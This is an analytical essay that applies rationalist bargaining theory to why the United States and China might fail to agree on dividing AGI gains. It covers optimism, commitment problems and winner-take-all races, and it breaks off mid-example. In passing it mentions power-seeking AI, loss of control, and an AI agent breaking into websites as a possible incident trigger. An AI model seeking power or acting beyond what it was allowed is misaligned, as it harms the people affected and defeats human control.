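# Bargaining failure when states disagree about the size and timing of AGI gains

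## What would states be bargaining over, and how can beliefs alone prevent a deal?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A state that expects wealth or military power from AGI can try to build it before its rivals do. It can also agree with them to develop AGI together, or to hold back separate efforts, and to divide the gains. Racing wastes some of those gains because rivals pay twice for the same research and have reason to skimp on safety. At worst, the race ends in war or catastrophe. Some division of the full gains should therefore leave every state better off than racing would. The puzzle is why governments might fail to find that division, or might see it and reject it.

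The same puzzle arises in the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) pointed out that both sides always lose something by fighting, so both would have done better to agree on the war's eventual outcome beforehand. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what kept the sides from that bargain, not just that each liked its chances. Fearon treats each state as a single decision maker and sets aside leaders who benefit from wars while their citizens bear the harm. The same simplification is convenient for AGI, but it leaves out a lot because companies do much of the building.

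### The pie and the contract zone

A joint project is an arrangement in which states develop AGI together, or restrain separate efforts, and divide the gains. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, sets out one detailed design. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project and would buy equity in it. The United States would hold 52 percent. The other founders, a group of close allies and makers of essential chip equipment, would together hold 15 percent. Countries that agreed to stop training the most advanced models would receive 10 percent, and the remaining 23 percent would go on sale. China would not be a founder, though the founders would encourage it to join. A deal between direct rivals is harder to reach and matters most for a race. The rivals are the leader, which is the state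 ahead in AI capability, and the follower, which is the state behind it.

What the parties are dividing depends partly on how they define AGI. Forethought's design requires a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, which the note describes as a much higher bar than some others use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires only that the system match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks, without mentioning cost. A system that equalled the best experts at every desk job, but cost more to run than their salaries, would be AGI under the second definition but not the first. A treaty that began payments "at AGI" could therefore start them years earlier or later depending on the definition. The draft treaty attached to the 2026 design refers the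 question to an expert committee if necessary.

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that AGI is worth a total of 100 to two states if they develop it jointly, and that a race would destroy 20 of that. The racing loss is the fraction destroyed, here one fifth. Both states believe that the leader has a 60 percent chance of winning the race and taking everything that is left. If they make no deal and race, the leader expects to get 48 (60 percent of 80) and the follower expects 32. These expected amounts are their disagreement payoffs.

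A state that cares only about the expected amount will refuse any share of the joint 100 that is smaller than its disagreement payoff. The leader's reservation share, the smallest it would accept, is therefore 48 percent, and the follower's is 32 percent. Any division that gives the leader more than 48 and less than 68 leaves both better off. These deals form the contract zone, and its width of 20 equals the amount the race would have destroyed. Fearon gives a similar example for war, in which two states have even odds of winning $100 and fighting costs each of them $20. Fighting is then worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each side between $31 and $69.

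Much real bargaining consists of attempts to change the reservation shares. Forethought lists threats that other countries could use to bring the United States into a joint project, such as refusing to sell it chip-making equipment, selling to China instead, or starting their own AGI programme. Each threat would lower what the United States could expect from going it alone. Offers of money, talent and priority access to scarce chips instead raise the value of joining. The disagreement payoff looks poor for countries outside a purely American project. In Forethought's account, they would have little control over AGI and little of the benefit, and at worst would face "total disempowerment". Given the same facts, a government that believed this would accept a small share, while one that did not would hold out for more.

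The bargaining model also assumes that states can divide the prize in any proportion. Fearon considered indivisible prizes as a possible cause of war but found them less convincing than his other explanations, because states can usually pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. Income from AGI can be divided as easily as shares in a company, but control over AGI is harder to divide. Under Forethought's design, votes follow equity, so the United States could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as what goals to build into the system, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. A rival government is less certain to regard a blocking vote as a real share of control than it is to accept a dividend.

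### Three ways to miss a deal

In the example, a contract zone exists, but the states could still fail to agree on a deal within it. Fearon argues that this can happen between rational states in only two ways.

One obstacle to a deal is private information combined with a reason to bluff. Governments know things about their own strength that their rivals do not. If they pooled this knowledge, they would see which deals were better than fighting, but a state that looks stronger gets better terms, so its rivals cannot simply take its word. According to Fearon, Russian leaders were almost certain before the war of 1904 that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence but could not use it to win concessions. The Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its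 forces, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. In an AGI race, a follower that had found a far cheaper training method could hardly prove it without giving the method away, and a follower that had found nothing could make the same claim. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's account to AI, adds that satellites can reveal the capacity of a rival's data centres but little about the algorithms they run.

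Fearon's other explanation is that a state may be unable to commit itself to future terms, which can prevent a deal even when the two sides agree on every fact. A rising power would like to promise moderation, but its neighbour knows that it will gain by demanding more once it is stronger. The neighbour may attack early to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it never expects an invasion. A leader in AI might likewise promise the follower a third of all AGI revenue for thirty years, but there might be no one able to make it pay by the time the first payment was due.

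The forum post considers commitment the more serious of Fearon's two problems. Its author thinks it more likely than not that a state which built artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI far beyond human ability) on its own would gain an advantage that no coalition could counter. This is a personal estimate, not a calculation, but the commitment problem can arise even at lower odds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) treats the problem as one of temptation, with an agreement being more stable the less a state would improve its chance of winning by breaking it first.

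Suppose the states have no secrets and will keep every promise. They may still have different priors, meaning that their beliefs differ even though neither side has information the other lacks. The opposite assumption, a common prior, is that the parties start from the same probabilities and differ only because of what each has since learned. Two governments might read the same test results, and one might expect AGI in three years because it extends the trend, while the other expects it in twenty-five because it doubts that the tests measure useful work. Neither is bluffing, and exchanging all their files might not change either forecast.

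Optimism about winning the race can prevent a deal by itself. Suppose both states agree that the prize is worth 100 and that racing would destroy 20 of it, but the leader puts its own chance of winning at 75 percent and the follower puts its own at 55 percent. The leader expects to get 60 from racing (75 percent of the remaining 80) and the follower expects 44, so neither will accept less. Together they want 104 out of 100, so the contract zone is empty. Their estimates add up to 130 percent, and the 30 points above 100 measure their combined optimism. The more a race would waste, the more optimism a deal can survive.

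*Bargaining with Optimism* (Yildiz 2010) surveys the economic work on this idea, much of which concerns lawsuits. The plaintiff and defendant both know that a trial will cost them money, but they go to trial anyway because each expects the judge to take its side. Scholars disagree about whether rational governments can differ in this way. Smith and Stam (2006) defend a model in which such beliefs are a fundamental potential cause of war. Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, liken this explanation to saying that nations fight because they like to.

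The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Inspectors can help with hidden capabilities, and an outside power that can punish violations can help with broken promises. Neither does much about a disagreement over what the same evidence means. A government facing a confident rival may not be able to tell whether that rival is bluffing, knows something secret or sincerely believes its claims. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges describes a version of this problem between bargaining AI systems, in which one party believes that its threat is credible, the other takes it for a bluff, and the conflict escalates. He adds that many priors are reasonable and that no rule of rationality determines which one to hold.

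### Four things to disagree about

So far the example has varied only one belief, the chance of winning. Governments can also disagree about how large the gains are, when they will come and how dangerous the race is. These disagreements can have different effects, so treating them as a single dispute between believers and sceptics can mislead.

Forethought contrasts two beliefs the US political elite might hold about the size of the gains. The elite might think AI will matter about as much as electricity, flight or the internet, in which case it would mainly want other countries to help fund the project. Or it might take seriously an "intelligence explosion", in which the efficiency of AI algorithms might improve a hundred-thousandfold within a year and the economy might come to double every year. An elite that expected this would accept much larger costs, and threats from other countries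 would also become more plausible. Forethought judges a joint project more likely if the elite expects an explosion, but thinks that belief is less likely to prevail. Because the comparison covers only one government's beliefs, it leaves open what happens when the leading state expects an explosion and a follower expects something more like electricity. Such a follower might accept the same percentage of the gains as one that expected an explosion, but still refuse to pay the fee for joining.

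A government that expects AGI in the 2040s will value the return on dues paid now less than one that expects AGI in two years. The date also affects who is likely to be ahead when AGI arrives. Forethought observes that on longer timelines, democracies other than the United States could build up their own AI capabilities. A state that is behind may therefore reject a fair offer today if it expects AGI to arrive late enough for it to catch up.

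States' beliefs about who would win are the most directly opposed, because the more likely a state thinks it is to win, the less likely it thinks the other is. These beliefs are also hard to correct because AI capabilities are notoriously difficult to measure. Goldstein gives this as one of his reasons for expecting misjudgement in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about conflict between people and machines, but it also applies to conflict between states.

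Unlike the other disagreements, disagreement about danger can make a deal easier to reach. In the original pie, where both states gave the leader a 60 percent chance, a follower that thought the race would destroy half the gains instead of a fifth would settle for 20 instead of 32. This widens the contract zone but weakens the follower's bargaining position. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes a hopeful argument from shared fear: if developing ASI carries a non-negligible chance of war, loss of control or political breakdown at home, the United States and China should both prefer that neither develops it.

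*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a model of investment timing and reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. In its "suicide region", rivals deploy as fast as they can even though each expects to lose by it, because moving first offers a slim chance of survival and following offers none. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because *The Manhattan Trap* compares racing with mutual restraint, while *Strategic Preemption* compares it with standing still as a rival carries on. A frightened state may badly want a deal and still keep racing because it doubts that the other side will stop.

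When parties disagree about events that both will eventually observe, they can also agree to a contingent contract, in which payments or duties depend on what happens. In the "high-low" settlements that Yildiz describes, for example, the two sides of a lawsuit go to trial but agree beforehand that the defendant will pay a high sum if it loses and a low one if it wins.

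## How far apart are beliefs about AGI, between and within the United States and China?

Governments rarely publish the probabilities that a bargaining model needs, so analysts have to infer Washington's and Beijing's expectations of AGI from speeches, plans and rules that also serve other purposes. The experts who do publish numbers don't negotiate treaties. The two governments appear to differ in how much they stake on being first, although this difference is less certain than people often claim. Experts disagree far more widely, and some of the largest disagreements are among Americans.

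### Reaching AGI first or spreading AI widely

According to a common account, Washington is betting on reaching AGI first, while Beijing is betting on spreading existing AI through its factories, schools and hospitals. If so, the United States, as the leader, would be bargaining over a huge prize it expects soon, and China, as the follower, over a modest one it expects to arrive gradually.

Some evidence supports the American half of this account. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes that recommendation alongside President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their "substantial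 lead", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026). Chatham House, a research institute in London, describes AGI as the key goal of the competition, because the winner would gain an advantage that its rivals could not match.

None of this is an official forecast that AGI is near. The commission can only recommend, and a president who wants to "win AI" may be thinking of chip sales and market share. The administration's terminology also makes its expectations harder to judge. Officials began to say "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order of September 2026, according to *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026), an article in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. So when Bessent talks about SI, he may mean any AI system, and the term is not evidence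 that he expects machines to surpass human ability. American policy also promotes AI adoption. One of the five working groups that the State Department proposed to its technology allies in November covers adoption in key sectors.

Claims about China's beliefs usually rest on the "AI Plus" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. The plan focuses on the use of AI, with adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Rendall and colleagues judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". China's chip purchases fit that reading. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military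 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that expected a long contest could accept losing a few years this way, but one convinced that AGI was two years away would have good reason to buy every chip it could get.

This behaviour has other explanations. A state that feared an American embargo would build its own chips even if it thought AGI was imminent, and a state that wanted to train the most advanced models without Washington's permission would have to. A state can also pursue adoption and race to AGI at the same time, since revenue from customers can pay for research. The strongest alternative explanation is China's shortage of advanced chips. A country that was behind and short of chips would emphasise adoption whatever it believed about AGI, because it would have a better chance of winning at adoption than in the race to AGI. The evidence that the two governments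 differ in emphasis is therefore stronger than the evidence that they differ in their forecasts.

Treating either government as having a single belief is also a simplification. Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions before playing them down in November. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote that month's new chip rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Trump said in September that reining in AI took only a smart president, according to a New York Times report that Rendall and colleagues cite. In November he said that both he and Xi Jinping wanted regulation. Chatham House adds that AI remains a peripheral concern for most decision-makers, and that the diplomats who would have to negotiate an agreement are largely unaware of what AI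 might do. This is hard to reconcile with its own description of a race for AGI, unless the people racing differ from those who would negotiate, which may well be the case. Divisions inside the Chinese government are harder for outsiders to see, but there is no reason to suppose they are smaller.

### One dialogue with two names

The clearest official evidence from 2026 is that the two governments agreed to talk about AI. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led a first round of AI discussions in the United States in September, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China–US AI dialogue takes the stage", UDN). The talks took place during wider trade consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described them as candid and constructive.

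After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, each government issued its own text, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" with its next exchange "in November 2026". The commitments are otherwise the same. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for warning each other about incidents.

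Trump wrote that Xi had seemed to like the new name. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported that China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said it "respects the US side's wording". The two names did no harm because nothing in the agreement depended on them. They would matter a lot in a contract that released payments when one side achieved "super intelligence", because one government uses that phrase for technology that already exists.

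The two sides also gave the dialogue different roles. Two days after the Chinese text appeared, a journalist asked the foreign ministry whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it an important pathway but said that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). A country that is behind in AI and outside the leader's alliances has an obvious interest in a forum where every state has a voice. The statement is equally consistent with a sincere view of AI as a common good and with a bargaining position.

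Analysts quoted in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US government broadcaster VOA, expected the channel to be narrow. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one trigger for a warning would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Both governments would first have to make their companies report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. None of this requires the two governments to agree on when AGI will come or what it will be worth. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

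Events in November support him so far. On 10 November Bessent told a Washington audience that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Five days later the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains from "hostile actors". Tseng reports that the declaration did not name China, but China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to "exclusive groupings". That same week the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres.

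Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", which may be why they could agree. Keeping a human in command puts neither side at much of a disadvantage if the other does the same, and it creates no gains to divide.

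UDN reported that the next round of the dialogue would take place on 27 November. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?", 2026), that later rounds cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from reporting accidents to restricting development, where beliefs about the value of being first start to matter.

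These exchanges already include beliefs about AI's dangers, and not all of them are reasons for restraint. Bessent described American labs as a "shield" against foreign AI and said that hackers were using dangerous Chinese models in cyberattacks. An official who thinks the main danger is a rival's AI has a reason to want a larger lead, while one who thinks the main danger is losing control of AI altogether has a reason to slow down, provided the rival does too. Either official might call AI extremely dangerous, so that description alone is little evidence of whether a government wants a deal.

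### When experts expect AGI, and what they mean by it

Experts often forecast dates for different milestones. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to Rendall and colleagues' summary, the researchers gave a 50 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated dates have quickly moved earlier since then, and many experts now expect AGI within a decade.

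Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, forecast that by 2027 AI would be capable of most economically valuable tasks done on a computer. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the RAND Corporation and the University of Pennsylvania. Chen and colleagues went further, arguing in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence.

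The earliest of these answers is at least twenty years before the survey's midpoint, but some of that gap reflects different definitions of AGI rather than different expectations about the future. "Nearly all tasks" includes plumbing and surgery, while "most computer-based tasks" does not. Someone could accept both Brundage's date and the survey's if they expected robots to take another twenty years to catch up with software. The RAND editors did not ask their contributors to use a particular definition of AGI. Most chose something like a system that does a general range of valuable tasks as well as people, with some autonomy.

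Experts who define AGI the same way still disagree somewhat about when it will arrive, because they weigh the same progress differently. For bargaining, the more immediate problem is that survey respondents are AI researchers, and nobody knows which of their views have reached American or Chinese leaders. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for as long as it remains theoretical. A foreign ministry that plans for AGI in 2047, or has no date in mind, may face a treasury that has been listening to people who expect it in 2027.

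Experts are also divided about danger. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of the researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that states willing to negotiate a limit would treat the risk as comparable to nuclear war in the 1960s, and notes that leading AI figures from both the United States and China have signed a statement to that effect. The signatures show that some people in both countries hold this view, but not that either government does. The paper also assumes that the states in such an agreement would have similar beliefs about AI's economic benefits, but estimates of those benefits diverge more than almost any others in the field.

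### Half a percent, or a century of progress in ten years

Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, cited by Chatham House, gives one of the lowest estimates. He expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by a total of around 0.5 percent over ten years. By contrast, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think it likely that continued scaling without an agreement to slow down would produce "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

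A rough calculation, not taken from any of these works, illustrates how far apart they are. Suppose an economy of $30 trillion, about the size of the American one, normally grows by 2 percent a year. After ten years it would produce about $37 trillion a year, and the sceptic's 0.5 percent more output would be worth about $180 billion a year. If the economy instead grew as much in those ten years as it normally would in a hundred, it would produce about $217 trillion a year, which is $180 trillion more than with normal growth and makes the optimist's gain about a thousand times the sceptic's.

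Much of the argument between those who expect faster growth and those who doubt it is about bottlenecks. Faster growth requires AI to help improve AI, in both software and chips, and the results to overcome physical limits on resources. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas don't change how people work until they have gone through procurement and production. A country can therefore be the first to invent something but still take a long time to profit from it, which is one reasonable argument for a strategy of adoption.

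Private investors are behaving as if the lowest estimates were wrong. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies will make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, and the companies have since raised their plans. That is about three times the yearly gain in the sceptical version of the example above. The companies are investing this much because they expect large gains or fear losing out to one another, and they could be mistaken. Their spending is weak evidence of what governments believe, because governments are not paying for it.

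Opinions are just as divided about how much military advantage AGI would bring. Some writers believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, perhaps by finding a rival's nuclear submarines or building an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon, who set out the bargaining problem in his account of war, disagrees in his essay for the RAND collection. He argues that a defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons, and that the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. Even a state that AGI had made far richer could not safely invade a rival with nuclear weapons. Others doubt that any advantage would last, because they expect spies to soon steal whatever produced it.

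A government that agreed with Fearon would expect to survive coming second, though with less money and influence, while one that believed the opposite would expect to lose its independence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whether or not they are right. Even if a disarming strike were technically impossible, a government could attack first because it feared that a rival would soon be capable of one.

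### How far ahead the United States is

Beliefs about who would win start from the present gap. The most specific figure for it is around seven months, which Finke takes from the researcher Emberson and reads as the lead of American models over Chinese ones. Bessent said of chips that the Chinese "are probably many years behind". Both can be right, because a country that makes poor chips can still train good models if it buys, rents or stockpiles better chips, or learns from methods that others have published. The new American rule on rented chips is an attempt to close the rental route.

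Without secret information, an American official can conclude from the gap in chips that the gap in models will widen as the restrictions take effect, while a Chinese official can conclude from the small gap in models, achieved despite those restrictions, that it will close once domestic chips improve. At a Council on Foreign Relations panel reported by VOA, McGuire similarly said that the United States has the advantage but China is close enough to believe that it can catch up.

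The seven-month figure is less certain than it looks, because it covers only the models that outsiders can test and leaves out anything a company keeps to itself. It also leaves out how widely each country uses AI, which matters most if the gains come from adoption. Rendall and colleagues expect parties to disagree about the balance of power because AI is so hard to measure, and they see a risk of war in which both sides think they have a good chance of winning.

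The value of a seven-month lead also depends on how quickly the follower can build and how soon AGI arrives. According to Finke, the quickest construction of a data centre for the most advanced AI took about four months, and the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site is twelve. A follower that obtained enough chips could therefore build a competitive site in roughly the time that it is behind. If AGI is twenty years away, seven months is about 3 percent of the remaining time, and the lead could easily be reversed. The same lead could be decisive if AGI is a year away and then improves itself as fast as Forethought's "intelligence explosion" allows. Two governments could therefore agree on the size of the gap and still give estimates of their own chances of winning that add up to far more than 100 percent.

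## When does each side's confidence of winning leave no acceptable split?

Racing wastes part of the prize, so states can still reach a deal despite some optimism about who would win. Economists who study lawsuits have worked out how much optimism still allows a deal.

### From a lawsuit to a race

In the lawsuit that Yildiz uses as an example, a plaintiff and a defendant are negotiating a settlement. If they fail, a judge will either order the defendant to pay a fixed sum or order nothing, and each side will have legal costs. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at p1, and the defendant puts the chance of that same verdict at p2. The plaintiff wants at least p1 times the sum, minus its own costs. The defendant will pay at most p2 times the sum, plus its own costs. No settlement satisfies both of them if

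p1 − p2 > joint legal costs ÷ the sum at stake.

Suppose a claim is for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. A plaintiff who thinks the chance of winning is 70 percent will accept no less than $60,000. A defendant who thinks the plaintiff's chance is 40 percent will offer no more than $50,000. No settlement is acceptable to both because their estimates differ by 30 percentage points, while their combined trial costs are only 20 percent of the claim.

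Yildiz points out that this failure doesn't depend on who makes the offers or in what order. Given what each side believes, no fixed payment would leave both better off, so even a skilled mediator couldn't find one that both would accept.

In an AGI race, each state's estimate refers to its own victory. The gap in beliefs is therefore the amount by which the two estimates add up to more than 1, which is the states' optimism. The cost of failing to agree is also a fraction of the prize instead of a fixed bill. If c is the racing loss and the states are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about the expected amount, the leader demands p1(1 − c) and the follower demands p2(1 − c). A split exists as long as

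(p1 + p2)(1 − c) ≤ 1,

which means that optimism can be no greater than c/(1 − c). If racing would destroy a tenth of the gains, a deal can survive 11 points of optimism. A loss of a fifth raises the limit to 25 points, and a loss of a third raises it to 50. If racing would destroy half the gains, even two states that were both certain of winning could agree to split them equally, because neither would expect to get more than half by racing.

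Suppose two states each put their own chance of winning at 80 percent and agree that racing would destroy a fifth of the gains. Each expects to get 64 out of 100 by racing, so together they demand 128, and no fixed split can satisfy both. An even split would be acceptable only if they expected racing to destroy at least 37.5 percent of the gains.

There may be no acceptable split even if neither state is wildly overconfident, because only the sum of their estimated chances of winning matters. A leader at 95 percent and a follower at 35 percent add up to 130 percent, the same as two states at 65 percent each. The leader's estimate might even be correct, in which case the deal would fail because the follower put its own chance at 35 percent instead of 5 percent.

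### When the states also disagree about the danger

The two governments may disagree about how much of the gains a race would destroy. If both are still 80 percent sure of winning but the leader expects a race to destroy only 5 percent, the leader's demand rises from 64 to 76. If the follower still expects a race to destroy 20 percent, the two demands add up to 140. If the follower instead expects it to destroy 75 percent, they add up to 96 and a deal becomes possible, but the follower can get no more than 24.

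In general, a deal exists if optimism, the amount by which p1 + p2 exceeds 1, is no greater than p1c1 + p2c2. Here p1 and p2 are the two states' estimates of their own chances of winning, and c1 and c2 are their estimates of the share of the gains that a race would destroy. The more confident a state is of winning, the more its estimate of the danger matters, because it expects to bear more of the loss. Evidence of danger would therefore do most to make a deal possible if it persuaded the more confident government.

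The formula also shows that disagreement about danger alone cannot prevent a deal. If the states agree on the odds, their demands add up to less than 100 whenever both expect some loss. A problem arises only if one state thinks racing is better than cooperating, perhaps because a joint project would be slow or would leak secrets. Treasury Secretary Bessent's description of American labs as a "shield" against foreign AI could reflect such a belief.

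Estimates of the loss can differ so much partly because they combine several dangers. *The Manhattan Trap* describes war, loss of control and the concentration of power at home as successive barriers that a state would have to overcome to win. If, for illustration, each had a one in ten chance of ruining the prize, the combined loss would be about 27 percent, enough to offset 37 points of optimism. A government that dismissed the risk of losing control would put the loss at 19 percent, enough to offset only 23 points. Officials who expected to hold the concentrated power themselves might not count it as a loss.

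*The Manhattan Trap* also argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is when control is most likely to fail. If so, a government that expects total victory should also expect a dangerous race. But a government could believe in the victory but not the danger, which would make it especially hard to bargain with.

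Measuring a loss as a fraction of the prize leaves out what states already have. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for a catastrophe in which a state loses more than it could have gained by winning. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe, based partly on the 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on that scale.

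Their paper is about when a state should pause, but its payoff formula also applies to how two states should divide the gains. Suppose again that two states are each 80 percent sure of winning and that the winner takes everything. If a catastrophe only wiped out the prize, each would demand 68 out of 100, and no split would satisfy both. If both thought a catastrophe was at least 1.2 times as bad as a safe victory was good, each would accept 50. A modest chance of disaster can therefore offset a lot of optimism if governments count what they would lose as well as what they would fail to gain.

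Disagreement about danger does more harm when states can only promise restraint and cannot pay each other. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two states that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives A and the other receives B. A state that keeps to the normal programme while its rival accelerates has a chance x of coming first, and if either state accelerates, both suffer the same loss. Mutual restraint is stable only if that loss exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B).

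The model assumes that the two states see the same risks and benefits. Suppose instead that they disagree, and let A be 100, B be 20 and x be one quarter, so that a state holds back only if it expects a shared loss of more than 20. A government that expects a loss of 40 would hold back if its rival did. But a rival that expects a loss of 10 will accelerate whatever the other does, and the worried government then does better by accelerating too, since it will bear the risk either way. The less worried government therefore decides the outcome. If the two could bargain over shares, the worried one could offer the other a larger part of the gains to slow down.

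Two sides that agree about the danger may still fail to cooperate. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk is low, racing is the only stable pattern among the strategies they focus on. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable, but the firms can instead settle into a stable pattern where the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, both patterns are stable, so the firms may race just because each expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

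### When the winner takes everything

The race in these examples leaves the loser with nothing, so a given amount of optimism is more likely to prevent a deal. *The Role of Judicial Discretion in Dispute Settlement* (Andreoni and Madoff, 2007) approaches this problem through a puzzle in American inheritance law. A study of one county found that 40 percent of disputed wills went to trial, while fewer than 8 percent of other civil cases need a court to resolve them. In most civil cases a judge can choose the size of the award, but an American judge can only uphold or reject a contested will.

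Suppose a judge rates the strength of the plaintiff's case from 0 to 100. If the award is proportional to the rating, a plaintiff who expects 55 instead of 45 expects only an extra 10 percent of the disputed money. If any rating above 50 wins everything, the same optimism makes the plaintiff expect to win instead of lose. In Andreoni and Madoff's example, each side thinks it has a 60 percent chance that the judge will find its case stronger. With proportional awards, they can settle if a trial would cost them a combined 10 percent of the stake. If the winner takes all, the combined cost must be at least 20 percent.

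In a test of this idea, 80 undergraduates were paired as a brother and sister arguing over $400,000 from their mother's estate. Each pair had fifteen minutes to settle in an online chatroom, and going to court would cost each student $10,000 of the imaginary money. When the judge could divide the estate, 10 of the 20 pairs settled. When the judge had to give everything to one side, 5 of 20 did, although the students were about equally overconfident under both rules.

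The experiment was small, and the students were playing for only a few dollars. In the paper's simplest regression, winner-take-all reduces the settlement rate by 25 percentage points with a standard error of 15, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard. The effect is larger and clearer in most of the regressions that account for how far apart each pair's views were.

The results also suggest that the contract-zone formula predicts too few settlements. When the judge could divide the money, on average the brothers expected to be awarded $245,000, while the sisters expected them to get $104,000. That gap is seven times the joint cost of going to court, so a pair with average beliefs should have had no contract zone, yet half the pairs settled. Some pairs probably had smaller gaps, and others may not have trusted their guesses enough to risk going to court.

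The loser of an AGI race may still get some of the gains, even without a judge to divide them, by copying the winner's methods or buying access to its systems. Abraham and colleagues count the benefits of adopting a rival's AGI as part of the losing state's payoff, and in their model restraint becomes easier as that payoff approaches the winner's. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that a mutual pause holds more easily when the winner's advantage is smaller.

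The same is true of bargaining over shares if states are risk-neutral. If the loser keeps a fraction b of whatever survives the race, the limit on optimism is c/(1 − c) divided by (1 − 2b). In the example, the two states are each 80 percent sure of winning and expect racing to destroy a fifth of the total. If the loser keeps a fifth of what is left, each state demands about 54 out of 100, which is still too much. If the loser keeps three tenths, each demands just under 50, and a deal is possible because less depends on who wins, even though the states are as confident as before.

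### States that fear losing

Winner-take-all also makes a trial more of a gamble, which should encourage risk-averse parties to settle, since they will accept a guaranteed amount smaller than the gamble's average result. Andreoni and Madoff note that this works against the effect they were looking for. Farber and Katz showed in 1979, according to Yildiz's summary, that risk aversion widens the contract zone if the main uncertainty is how the judge will rule, because it makes going to court less attractive without changing what a settlement is worth.

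Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) models a deal between the United States and China in which caution makes a large difference. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which lets it take nearly all future resources. The winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1, and both governments agree on the odds. They value resources logarithmically, so each tenfold increase is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000.

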